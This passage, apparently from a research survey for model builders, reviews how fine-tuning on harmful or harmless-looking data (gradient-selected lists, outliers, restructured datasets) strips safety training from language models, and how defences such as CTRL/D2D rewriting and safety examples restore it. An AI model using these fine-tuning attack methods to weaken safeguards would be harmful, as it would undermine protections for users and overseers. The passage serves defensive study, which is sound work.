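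The causal analysis has the same weakness. Pandey and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each property's effect came through changes in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while reading text. They found an indirect effect of this kind for prompt toxicity (p = 0.0053). They also report a direct effect of toxic answers on attack success, but with a p-value of 0.588, it has no real support in the data. A convincing causal test would vary one property while keeping the others fixed, and nobody did this. A builder can use these properties to decide which examples to look at first, but not to reject examples automatically.

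### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

Even a careful reader can miss some damaging examples, because their content is harmless. In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used two methods to search ordinary training data for examples that resembled harmful ones. One compared the model's internal representations of the examples, and the other compared their gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. The researchers favoured examples close to harmful data and far from safe data.

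A short calculation shows why gradients matter. Let ℓ be the training loss on an example, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the wanted answer. One small training step of size η on a harmless example *x* changes the loss on a harmful example *h* by approximately

$$\Delta \ell(h) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(h).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the loss on *h* falls. The model then becomes more likely to give the harmful answer without training on it.

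A model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 of the selected examples, compared with fewer than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. The selected examples were often lists, bullet points or mathematics questions. Pandey and colleagues may have seen so little damage from Alpaca partly because a few examples with harmful-looking gradients could have little effect among thousands of ordinary ones.

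Later researchers looked for other ways to find or create such examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on outliers, the unusual examples in a harmless dataset, can also undo safeguards. It criticizes attacks that rely on only 100 selected examples as unrealistic. *Mimicking User Data* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can weaken safeguards by manipulating the structure of almost any task-specific dataset, and checking topics alone would miss this manipulation. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also studies harmless fine-tuning that misaligns models.

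### A screening procedure

These experiments suggest a sequence of checks, from a quick reading to a trial run. The sequence is untested, and Pandey and colleagues leave open whether screening a dataset can predict how vulnerable a model will become.

The builder should check the answer before the topic. A good way to judge an answer is to delete its warnings and ask whether the rest would help an attacker. For example, the builder could apply this test to an answer to "How do phishing emails get past spam filters?"

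| Answer | Decision |
|---|---|
| Explains in general terms why filters miss some messages and how to report them | Keep |
| Gives steps for getting a phishing email through | Remove |
| Gives the same steps and adds that phishing is illegal | Remove, or rewrite without the steps |
| Refuses to discuss spam filters | Remove, because it would teach over-refusal |

This check misses harmless answers that weaken safeguards through their format or their effect on the weights. It would also pass most of Qi and colleagues' ten obedience examples. Reading every answer is slow, and a model may not be able to do it instead. When ElZemity and colleagues asked commercial models to reword their data, many refused. They used DeepSeek-R1 partly because it had fewer safeguards and could run on their own machines.

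Next, the builder can search the whole set for technical compliance, meaning answers that agree to a request and supply commands, pseudo-code or an ordered procedure. A person should review these answers before removing any, because instructions for securing a server can look much like instructions for breaking into one. The search will miss dangerous methods described in plain prose. Lists and mathematics questions are also worth counting, but they are far too common and useful to remove on that basis alone.

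A builder with access to the model's weights can also rank examples by how closely their gradients or representations resemble those of known harmful examples. The ranking depends on which harmful examples are used, so a set of malware examples could miss text that weakens refusals about self-harm. The ranking may also miss damaging outliers that don't resemble any of the known examples.

The last check is to fine-tune a trial model on the candidate set alone and measure the change in safety. The builder needs to compare the result with the model before fine-tuning and with a copy trained for the same number of steps on general text of similar length. If both trained copies lose about the same amount of safety, fine-tuning in general is the likely cause. If the copy trained on security text loses more, something in that text is probably responsible. The builder can then retrain without the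 flagged examples to see whether they caused the loss.

The trial needs many more than 80 test requests. If two models have attack success rates near a proportion *p*, and each answers *n* requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a rate of 20%, the margin is 12 percentage points with 80 requests, 5.5 points with 400 and 3 points with 1,400. Giving both models the same requests usually narrows the margin somewhat. Training several copies with different random seeds also helps, because one unlucky training run could otherwise look like a fault in the data.

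A trial on a small model takes less compute, but its result may not hold for a larger one. The final trial should therefore use the model the builder intends to protect, with the planned learning rate and number of training passes. Even then, weakened safeguards in one harm category may not show in an average, so each category needs enough test requests to be measured separately. Passing the trial shows only that the set does not weaken safeguards by itself. The set may still do nothing to protect the model when it is fine-tuned on harmful examples.

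## Rewriting general text to carry safety content, and what that costs

A builder can avoid the dangers of security text by using rewritten general text instead. Liu and colleagues described a method for producing it, called CTRL, in an October 2024 preprint. They renamed the method D2D in *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the version they published at EMNLP, a language processing conference. The steps are nearly the same in both papers.

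### How the rewriting works

The method needs a list of safety phrases. Liu and colleagues collected more than 300 papers on subjects such as privacy, fairness and transparency from three years of AI and security conferences. They extracted phrases with GraphRAG, a tool that organises documents into a network of linked concepts, and had GPT-4o remove terms related to attacks, such as "trojaning". More than 500 phrases remained, including "evidence-based", "reliable sources" and "ethical obligations".

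The text to rewrite comes from Alpaca, from a similar collection called Dolly, and from the harmless part of BeaverTails. GPT-4o receives a question, its answer and the phrases, and rewrites only the answer. It is instructed to keep the original information, use some of the phrases, add new ideas, and be informative and responsible.

GPT-4o rewrites each answer at many sampling settings, which control how it picks the next token. One setting is the temperature, *T*. If the model gives token *w* the probability *P*(*w* | *c*) after the context *c*, the adjusted probability is

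$$P_T(w\mid c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w'}P(w'\mid c)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks the most likely token more often. The other setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With a top-p of 0.75, the model would choose between the first two tokens at a temperature of 1, but would always pick the first at a temperature of 0.5.

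Liu and colleagues use the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each setting. They try all 16 combinations because they had found in earlier work that raising either setting didn't consistently raise or lower perplexity.

GPT-4o then rates every rewrite from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, comprehensiveness and usefulness, and the average is the rewrite's helpfulness score. In every round, the method discards any rewrite that scores more than 10% below the original answer, so small losses can't build up from round to round. Of the remaining rewrites, the three with the highest perplexity go on to the next round, where GPT-4o rewrites each at all 16 settings. The process stops after five rounds because further rounds hardly improved the defence.

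The method never checks that a rewrite contains safety content. It relies entirely on GPT-4o following the instruction to use the phrases, and the defence was much weaker when Liu and colleagues left the phrases out.

### One question through one round

Liu and colleagues illustrate a round with the question "How can AI be used?" The original answer lists uses such as automating repetitive tasks and analysing data. The table shows three possible rewrites, with the illustrative scores from the 2025 paper.

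| Rewrite | Perplexity | Helpfulness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists much the same uses in different words | 3.1 | 5.0 | Passes the helpfulness check but ranks lower |
| Mixes pieces of the answer with random symbols | 60.3 | 1.0 | Fails the helpfulness check |
| Adds a section on ethical and responsible use, including good data to reduce bias | 7.8 | 5.0 | Passes and ranks highest |

If the original answer scored 5.0, the cut-off would be 4.5. The garbled rewrite misses the cut-off despite having by far the highest perplexity, and the rewrite about responsible use is selected. In a full round with 16 rewrites, two others would also be selected.

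The training loss per token is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so fine-tuning starts at a loss of 1.13 on the first rewrite, 2.05 on the winner and 4.10 on the garbled one. The winner therefore gives the model more to learn than the first rewrite. The garbled text gives it even more to learn, but none of it is useful.

### What the sampling and the helpfulness check contribute

Liu and colleagues tested how much each step matters by repeating the defence without it. The results below are for models that received rewritten text before, during and after training on explicitly harmful examples. The helpfulness scores are for the trained models' answers to general questions.

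| Version of the method | Llama-3-8B safety rate | Llama-3-8B helpfulness | Qwen3-4B safety rate | Qwen3-4B helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.2% | 3.91 | 92.1% | 3.88 |
| Without varied sampling | 81.2% | 3.87 | 77.6% | 3.81 |
| Without the helpfulness check | 68.7% | 1.18 | 54.5% | 1.51 |

Without the helpfulness check, the models became almost useless. The score of 1.18 is close to the minimum of 1, and a separate measure of how closely Llama-3-8B's answers matched reference answers fell from 0.88 to 0.26. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the search selecting disorganized text, which the models then learned from. The safety rate of 68.7% means little for such a model, since a nonsensical answer can't help an attacker.

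Removing varied sampling did much less damage. According to the preprint, GPT-4o then wrote only three outputs for the next round. If all three were kept, perplexity played no part in selecting them, so the drop of 18 percentage points in Llama-3-8B is the closest either paper comes to testing that selection. The number and variety of rewrites also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

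For the other models, the two papers report the same safety rates under different model names. Without varied sampling, the preprint lists 84.7% for Llama-2-13B and 73.6% for Vicuna-13B, while the 2025 paper lists those rates for Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, respectively. The other safety rates in this set of experiments are shifted between models in the same way, so at least one paper has probably mislabelled them. The table above leaves those models out. Llama-3-8B's safety rates are the same in both papers, and Qwen3-4B appears only in the 2025 paper.

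### Why unexpected text might protect a model

A model damaged by harmful fine-tuning assigns low probability to safe answers. Liu and colleagues therefore reasoned that fine-tuning it on low-probability text that promotes safety would restore the safe behavior it had lost.

After the defence, Llama-3-8B's perplexity had fallen on safe answers, risen on harmful ones, and hardly changed on general text. We would expect this from any defence that works, because a model that usually gives safe answers has to assign them a fairly high probability. The result therefore doesn't show that the high perplexity of the training text caused the improvement.

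Text can also be unexpected for reasons unrelated to safety, such as rare words or an odd layout. A refusal to explain bomb-making is unexpected to a damaged model because the model has learned to comply, but an answer about office software that mentions "ethical obligations" may be unexpected only because people seldom write that way. Liu and colleagues measured the first effect and assumed the second would work the same way.

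### The earlier method that lowered perplexity

In *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (May 2024), the same group lowered the text's perplexity instead. Because an intact model has its lowest perplexity on safe answers, they reasoned that training on other low-perplexity text would strengthen its tendency to give such answers.

| | May 2024 method | CTRL/D2D |
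|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity | Lower | Higher |
| Model that measures it | Intact model | Damaged model (preprint); model that needs protection (2025 paper) |
| Instruction for rewriting | Answer from an alternative perspective | Add safety phrases and new ideas |
| Quality checks | Helpfulness and readability | Helpfulness |
| Sampling settings | 25 | 16 |
| Survivors and rounds | 3 survivors, 5 rounds | 3 survivors, 5 rounds |

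The readability check compared the grammatical structure of each sentence with more than 50,000 sentences written by people.

The earlier method also reduced harm. When the group trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, the attack success rate was 81.5%. Adding as many rewritten examples as there were harmful ones reduced it to 23.5%. In a second experiment, they trained the model on the 2,000 examples and rewritten versions of a quarter of them, then fine-tuned it on 50 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 43.1%, compared with 95.2% without the rewritten text. This protection failed against larger numbers of harmful examples. Neither experiment had a control that added the same number of unrewritten examples, so some of the benefit may have come from adding more harmless data.

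The two methods may be less contradictory than they seem, because they measure perplexity with different models. Text that resembles safe answers closely enough could have low perplexity on an intact model and high perplexity on a damaged one, in which case both methods would select it.

This explanation fails if CTRL/D2D measures perplexity with an intact model. The 2025 paper describes the measuring model only as the one that needs protection. When safety training comes before the customer's data, that model is still intact, so the two methods would select opposite kinds of text. Since both reduced harm, the direction of the change in perplexity may matter less than something they share, such as the extra helpful answers. The drop without varied sampling is some evidence that selection matters, but it isn't conclusive.

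A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether perplexity affects safety. Researchers could have GPT-4o write 16 versions of each answer, all with the safety phrases, and discard any that fail the helpfulness check. They could then train one copy of the model on the versions with the highest perplexity, another on those with the lowest, and a third on versions picked at random. If all three copies were equally safe, builders could stop measuring perplexity.

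Until someone runs such a test, a builder who follows the method should measure perplexity with a damaged copy of the model, as the preprint describes. Making this copy takes an extra fine-tuning run on harmful examples, and the builder has to keep it secure.

Using an intact model instead is risky because harmful text has high perplexity on it. In one of the preprint's comparisons, Liu and colleagues discarded the half of the fine-tuning data with the highest perplexity on an intact model, and Llama-3-8B's safety rate rose from 15.2% to 51.2%. Selecting for high perplexity on such a model could therefore favour text that shares some features with harmful answers. Rewritten text needs the same screening as any other candidate safety set, including the trial fine-tuning run.

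### What the rewriting costs

Liu and colleagues describe their method as free of overhead, because it adds no training steps and doesn't slow down the finished model. But preparing the text takes a great many calls to GPT-4o. With *s* sampling settings, *k* survivors and *r* rounds, the number of rewrites for one source text is

$$N=s+(r-1)\,k\,s=16+4\times3\times16=208.$$

This estimate assumes that GPT-4o writes one output at each setting, which neither paper specifies, and that three rewrites survive every round. Three outputs per setting would triple the estimate.

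The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about how many of the 10,000 training examples to rewrite. The share is 5% (500 examples) in the main text but 10% (1,000) in the table of settings. For 500 examples, GPT-4o would produce 104,000 rewrites and rate each on four scales, for a total of 416,000 ratings.

GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in April 2026, according to PE Collective's *GPT-4o Pricing* (2026). LLM Reference's *GPT-4o on OpenAI API* still listed those prices in May. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the table below also uses OpenAI's current prices of $5 and $30 for the model it sells as "chat-latest".

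The calculation assumes answers of 400 tokens. Each rewriting request contains 2,600 tokens, of which about 2,000 are the safety phrases. Each of the four ratings takes 800 tokens of input and 10 of output. These lengths are guesses. The cost of writing and rating one candidate with GPT-4o is then

$$\frac{5{,}800\times\$2.50+440\times\$10}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$0.0189.$$

| Model and price | One text | 500 texts | 1,000 texts | 5,000 texts |
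|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | $3.93 | $1,970 | $3,930 | $19,700 |
| GPT-4o, batch | $1.97 | $980 | $1,970 | $9,830 |
| chat-latest, standard | $8.78 | $4,390 | $8,780 | $43,900 |

Batch processing costs half the standard price but can take up to 24 hours. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists the same terms. Each round needs one batch for rewrites and another for ratings, so five rounds could take up to ten days.

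Longer answers cost more, and at 1,000 tokens each, 500 texts would come to about $3,370 with GPT-4o at the standard price. A developer who protects several models may also have to repeat the search for each one, since perplexity depends on the model used to measure it.

A safety set made from free source text can therefore still be fairly expensive. By the earlier estimates, 500 model-written refusals cost $1,520 and 5,000 cost $4,400, including human checks. Rewriting 500 texts with GPT-4o costs somewhat more than 500 refusals at the standard price and less at the batch price, but rewriting 5,000 costs more than twice as much as 5,000 refusals even at the batch price. The real gap is probably wider, because the rewriting figures include no human checks and the refusal figures allow a generous $0.11 for each model call. Unless the builder uses the more expensive model, rewriting is still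 much cheaper than having three experts check 5,000 detailed answers on dangerous subjects, which came to $39,800.

A builder can measure perplexity on their own hardware without calling GPT-4o, so they can save money by ranking the rewrites by perplexity first and then rating them from the top until three pass. This selects the same three rewrites as rating them all, apart from any randomness in the ratings. If half the rewrites pass, each text needs about 30 helpfulness scores instead of 208, and the cost for 500 texts falls from $1,970 to about $1,220.

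Cutting the cost further might weaken the defence. Generating only three rewrites per round, as in the version without varied sampling, would reduce the cost for 500 texts to about $140, but that version's safety rate on Llama-3-8B was 81.2%, compared with 99.2% for the full search. Keeping the full search but switching to GPT-4o mini, which PE Collective lists at $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens, would cost about $120. The published experiments all used GPT-4o, so a builder would have to test whether a smaller model's rewrites protect as well.

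## Choosing between security-topic examples and general text

By the estimates above, 500 rewritten general texts cost roughly as much as 500 model-written refusals on security-sensitive topics, so at that size a builder can choose whichever protects better. Only one published experiment appears to compare the two directly, a short test near the end of the October 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues. Its results slightly favour security topics.

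### The direct comparison

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on data that was 10% harmful, and trained them on safety examples before, during and after the harmful training. One set of safety examples was security-topic text as collected, and another was security-topic text that GPT-4o rewrote in the same way as general text. The table compares the results for these sets with those for general text, all under explicitly harmful training. Helpfulness is again scored from 1 to 5 on general questions.

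| Safety examples | Llama-3-8B safety rate | Llama-3-8B helpfulness | Mistral-7B safety rate | Mistral-7B helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 3.74 | 11.7% | 2.84 |
| Security topics, as collected | 90.7% | 4.02 | 89.5% | 3.36 |
| Security topics, rewritten | 100% | 4.19 | 99.3% | 3.72 |
| General text, rewritten | 99.2% | 4.11 | 96.5% | 3.61 |
| General text, rewritten without safety phrases | 52.6% | 3.87 | – | – |

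The last row omits Mistral-7B because later versions of the work give a different figure for it.

The researchers repeated the test with an attack that trains the model to regard itself as absolutely obedient. Llama-3-8B's safety rate was 94.8% with security text as collected and 100% with rewritten text, whether security or general. Mistral-7B's rate was 94.6% with security text as collected, 100% with rewritten security text and 98.0% with rewritten general text.

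Liu and colleagues concluded that builders may not need costly security-topic text, because it gives no significant advantage. They didn't run a statistical test, so "significant" here only means large.

### How much the subject adds

When GPT-4o had rewritten both kinds of text, training on security topics instead of general text raised Llama-3-8B's safety rate by 0.8 percentage points and Mistral-7B's by 2.8 points. Differences this small could come from chance in a single training run. But the safety rates were also so close to 100% that the differences could not have been much larger. Mistral-7B failed to give a safe answer to 3.5% of requests after training on general text, five times the 0.7% after training on security text.

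GPT-4o also scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 5, which leaves a little more room for differences. Llama-3-8B averaged 4.81 with rewritten general text and 4.91 with rewritten security text, and Mistral-7B averaged 4.68 and 4.96. The order was the same for both models under the obedience attack. In all four comparisons, rewritten security text also had the higher helpfulness score, and its safety rate was never lower. The advantage may therefore be real, but it is small, and the four comparisons are not independent because they share models and training text.

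Without the added safety phrases, the gap was much larger. Llama-3-8B's safety rate was 90.7% with security text as collected and 52.6% with general text rewritten without the phrases, a difference of 38.1 points. This difference is only suggestive, because the two sets differ in more than their subject. The results also don't cover every combination of subject and treatment.

| Subject | As collected | Rewritten without safety phrases | Rewritten with safety phrases |
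|---|---|---|---|
| Security topics | 90.7% | Not tested | 100% |
| General text | Not tested | 52.6% | 99.2% |

A fair comparison would set the 90.7% safety rate with security-topic examples against the rate with general text as collected. If that text protected no better than no defence, its safety rate would be 15.2%, and security topics would add 75.5 points. If its safety rate were 70%, they would add only 20.7 points.

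Fine-tuning on unmodified general text could plausibly make a model either less safe or safer. It could do harm because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) confirmed for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. But those models' safeguards were intact before the fine-tuning. If a model has just learned to give harmful answers, further training on ordinary helpful answers might partly displace them.

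The 52.6% is hard to explain because it is 37.4 points higher than the result with no defence. GPT-4o may still have been instructed to be responsible, which could have led it to add some safety content even without the list of phrases.

Security-topic examples also usually contain refusals or warnings, which ordinary text lacks. Part of the 38.1 points could therefore come from showing the model how to refuse rather than from the subject matter.

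The experiment gives much better evidence about the safety phrases. Adding them to rewritten general text, without changing its subject, raised Llama-3-8B's safety rate from 52.6% to 99.2%. Safety-minded wording can apparently make up for most of what general text lacks, at least when the model trains on it at all three points.

### Mixing the examples into harmful data

The 2025 EMNLP paper contains a different comparison. As a baseline for their own method, Liu and colleagues mixed security-topic examples into the fine-tuning data without rewriting them. The matching result for general text comes from mixing in rewritten examples during harmful training. The table gives both results for explicitly harmful training.

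| Model | Safety rate, security topics as collected | Safety rate, rewritten general text | Helpfulness, no defence | Helpfulness, security topics as collected | Helpfulness, rewritten general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 83.6% | 3.74 | 3.62 | 3.80 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78.4% | 79.6% | 3.63 | 3.65 | 3.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.5% | 72.2% | 3.51 | 3.56 | 3.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 74.6% | 3.61 | 3.54 | 3.74 |

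Averaged over all four models and both attacks, the difference between security text and general text was almost zero, but the better choice varied by model. Under one attack, security text did better on Mistral-7B by 12.3 points, general text did better on Qwen3-4B by 13.4 points, and the choice made little difference on the other two models. Under the obedience attack, security text did better on Mistral-7B by 9.3 points and general text did better on Qwen3-4B by 6.9 points.

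This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter either, because only the general text had been rewritten. It does match a choice that many builders face, between using security examples as they are and rewriting general text. Rewritten general text made Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B about one point safer than the security examples did, but it made Mistral-7B less safe than the security examples did. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the models differ, so a builder would have to try both options on the model that needs protection.

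Models trained on rewritten general text scored between 0.13 and 0.24 higher on helpfulness than models trained on security text in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Mistral-7B under explicitly harmful training, where the model trained on rewritten general text scored 0.12 lower.

Security text reduced helpfulness only slightly in Liu and colleagues' results, although they say it "notably reduces" usefulness. Compared with no defence, it lowered helpfulness by an average of 0.03 under explicitly harmful training and 0.12 under the obedience attack. In the preprint, where the models trained on security text at all three points, helpfulness went up.

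The best choice may also depend on how often the model trains on the safety examples. Mistral-7B was safer with security text when the examples were mixed in once, but safer with rewritten general text when they were added at all three points (96.5%, compared with 89.5% for security text as collected). The extra rounds added 24.3 points with general text and only 5 with security text. However, the security figures come from different versions of the work, so the two experiments may have used different examples or amounts.

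Results for Self-Distil, another of the paper's baselines, suggest that rewriting can help without any safety phrases. In this method, the model rewrites its own training data. Under explicitly harmful training, Llama-3-8B's safety rate was 87.8% with Self-Distil and 83.6% with Liu and colleagues' method, which mixes in rewritten text. Under the obedience attack, Self-Distil did much worse, at 64.2% compared with 85.2%. Self-Distil may work partly by changing the harmful answers themselves, which Liu and colleagues' method leaves untouched.

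### Before, during or after harmful training

The table adds the other models in the EMNLP paper to the earlier Llama-3-8B results by timing, again for explicitly harmful training.

| When the model trains on rewritten general text | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Before | 44.6% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| During | 83.6% | 79.6% | 72.2% | 74.6% |
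| After | 91.7% | 93.1% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| All three | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 92.1% |

Llama-3-8B scored between 3.80 and 3.91 for helpfulness with the rewritten text and 3.74 without it, so the protection didn't make the model less helpful.

A publisher of open weights controls only the training done before release. When rewritten general text was used at that stage, all four models still gave no safe answer to more than half of the requests after harmful training. That is a real improvement on no defence, but it can't be relied on to stop a deliberate attacker.

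Such a publisher can't use the direct comparison of subjects to decide which text to use. Liu and colleagues made that comparison only with examples at all three points, where the last round produces most of the effect. Security topics could be far better or worse than general text before release without the difference showing in the results.

An attacker can also use more harmful data. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues kept rewritten general text at 10% of the fine-tuning set and raised the harmful share from 2% to 20%. The safety rate fell to about 21%, close to the level with no defence. The defence worked better when the model trained on the rewritten text last, even with only 5% rewritten text and 20% harmful examples. In the EMNLP paper, 10% rewritten text could also counter a 20% harmful share when the model trained on the rewritten text at all three points.

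These experiments varied only the amount of general text, so they don't show whether fewer security-topic examples could give the same protection. If they could, the cost comparison would change.

### Discrepancies between the versions

The preprint and the EMNLP paper describe different experiments but give the same 30 safety rates, identical to one decimal place. The rates cover Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B under two attacks and five conditions: no defence, and rewritten general text before, during, after or at all three points.

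| | October 2024 preprint | 2025 EMNLP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of rewritten text, main text | Equal to the harmful examples | Half the harmful examples, or 5% of the fine-tuning set |
| Amount of rewritten text, table of settings | 10% of the fine-tuning set | 10% of the fine-tuning set |
| Source of the text to rewrite | Outside the fine-tuning set | Inside the fine-tuning set |
| Examples per weight update | 10 | 16 |
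| Maximum length of an example | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Llama-3-8B safety rate, all three points | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B helpfulness, all three points | 4.11 | 3.91 |

New training runs with different settings would almost certainly have changed some of the 30 rates. The simplest explanation is that Liu and colleagues reused their earlier safety results and scored helpfulness again, perhaps on different questions. If they reused those results, the settings in the EMNLP paper may not be the ones that produced its safety rates.

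The published safety rates could come from either 500 or 1,000 rewritten texts, and the EMNLP paper doesn't report how much security-topic text its baseline used. If the researchers used 1,000 security examples and only 500 general ones, general text would be more effective per example than the table suggests.

Builders should also avoid comparing helpfulness scores from the preprint with those from the EMNLP paper. In the preprint, Llama-3-8B scored 4.02 with security text as collected and 4.11 with rewritten general text. Replacing the 4.11 with the EMNLP paper's 3.91 would make the security text's score the higher of the two.

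The apparent mislabelling of models described earlier also affects the results without the safety phrases. It already appears in a February 2025 version by Liu and colleagues, which no longer included Llama-2-13B. Someone may have deleted the last column of numbers instead of the Llama-2-13B column, which would have left some of the remaining numbers under the wrong headings. Llama-3-8B's results are unaffected.

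The only direct test of subject matter compares rewritten security text with rewritten general text. Both 2025 versions, including the one EMNLP accepted, omit this comparison without giving a reason. The result may still be right, but it is a weak basis for an expensive decision. The published paper also gives each safety rate as a single value, with no range across repeated training runs.

### Evidence from other groups

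No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison, but two experiments with different aims help answer parts of the question. One varied the subject of a refusal, and the other used harmless data from an unrelated subject to repair a model.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, after which its attack success rate was 95.2%. They then trained separate copies of the damaged model on one safety example each. Eleven of the examples came from different harm categories, and three were refusals they call "general".

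| Subject of the one safety example | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Child abuse | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |
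| Three "general" refusals | 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% |

The test requests covered many subjects, so an example about one subject restored safe behaviour on most of the others. Protection can therefore spread between topics, as earlier experiments had shown for damage. Zhang and colleagues also compared how single refusals and a whole safety set would change the model's weights. The main directions of change overlapped by between 0.75 and 0.94 across four models, where 1 means complete overlap. This fits the idea that refusals on different subjects train much the same behaviour.

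"General" has a different meaning here from "general text". Zhang and colleagues' sample request for it is "How can I bypass system security checks?", which is a security-sensitive topic. All 14 examples deal with requests the model should not fulfil, so the experiment doesn't show that an example about cooking would work.

The differences between the harm categories may not come from the subject either. The sample "general" answer begins by apologising and declining, whereas the sample answer about cracking a WiFi password explains that doing so may be illegal and recommends legitimate networks. With only one example per category, differences in wording could account for much of the gap between 0.6% and 16.4%.

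The other experiment used harmless data with no refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The researchers produced this effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained one copy of the misaligned model on secure code and another on correct health advice, giving each copy 35 updates of four examples.

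After training on secure code, 0.1% of the test answers (a single ambiguous answer) were still misaligned. After training on health advice, 0.5% were. The health advice therefore removed nearly all of the measured misbehaviour, even though it was on an unrelated subject and contained no refusals.

Matching the subject still helped, as the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one trained on health advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that data from the same subject reverses the original training more effectively, while data from another subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading. On a wider set of tests, both kinds of data reduced misbehaviour, but some of it remained above its original level after 180 updates.

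If harmful fine-tuning works the same way, general text could restore a model's overall reluctance to help with harmful requests but leave it too willing to help with those on the subject of the attack. This is an inference from a different kind of damage, since the researchers measured broad misbehaviour rather than refusals of harmful requests. They also warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment. Health advice is also more sensitive than cooking or spreadsheets, because a wrong answer can hurt someone.

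### Making the choice

For the same number of examples, rewriting can cost more than obtaining security-topic text. The table shows the earlier cost estimates alongside Llama-3-8B's safety rates from the preprint. The estimates are for checked model-written refusals and for rewriting with GPT-4o at its standard price.

| Safety set of 1,000 examples | Estimated cost | Safety rate with examples at all three points |
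|---|---|---|
| Security topics, as collected | $1,840 | 90.7% |
| General text, rewritten | $3,930 | 99.2% |
| Security topics, rewritten | $5,770 | 100% |

The costs apply only if the security-topic text consists of simple refusals, and Liu and colleagues don't describe the text they used. If it does, general text costs about a third less than rewritten security text. The saving is much larger if experts have to write the security answers, because 1,000 of those cost $20,810 before any rewriting.

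Security-topic refusals are the better choice for a builder who can't afford rewriting, because they protected well without it, whereas nobody has shown that untouched general text protects at all. A builder who already has a good set of refusals could use it unchanged and measure the result before paying for rewriting, since the gain on Llama-3-8B was 9.3 points with examples at all three points. GPT-4o may also decline to rewrite some of the more sensitive text, as other commercial models did when ElZemity and colleagues asked them to reword their examples.

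Rewritten general text is a reasonable choice for a service provider that can train the model during and after the customer's fine-tuning. But the average safety rate can be high even when the model fails on a rare subject, such as nerve agents, so a provider that is especially worried about a few subjects should include some examples on each of them. Liu and colleagues didn't test combining the two kinds of text.

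The published helpfulness scores aren't enough to choose between the two, because they come from general questions and would miss most over-refusal. A model could answer questions about office software perfectly and still refuse to explain how a bank detects fraud. Sets of refusals seem more likely to cause this problem than rewritten general text, which always answers the question, but neither version of the work measures over-refusal.

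A customer whose data is from a specialist field needs a separate test. Liu and colleagues left healthcare and cybersecurity to future work, partly because public data is scarce. In a cybersecurity company's data, ordinary and harmful examples may share much of their vocabulary, so safety examples about cooking or spreadsheets might do little to teach the model which of the company's requests to refuse.

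## Deciding how many topics and how many examples to include

A set of 500 safety examples could contain 100 examples in each of five harm categories, or about 36 in each of 14. The builder also has to decide whether 500 is a sensible total, since published advice ranges from a single example to several thousand. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of topics and the number of examples in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. But they attacked their models with prompts rather than harmful fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence.

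### The Egida experiments

The group, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, built a dataset called Egida from 2,949 dangerous requests in nine public collections. They labelled each request by hand with one or more of 27 narrow topics, then grouped the topics into nine broad ones, such as cybercrime, violent crimes and health. They also applied 20 attack styles, which are ways of rewording a request to stop a model from refusing it. One style puts the request in the past tense, and another hides it in Python code. Including the original wordings, this gave 61,830 requests.

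One study used six broad topics and 11 attack styles for training and kept the rest for testing. The test topics were illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes such as fraud, and health. A model could therefore improve on the test only if its training carried over to new topics and new styles.

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), in which each example has a request *x*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. Training minimises

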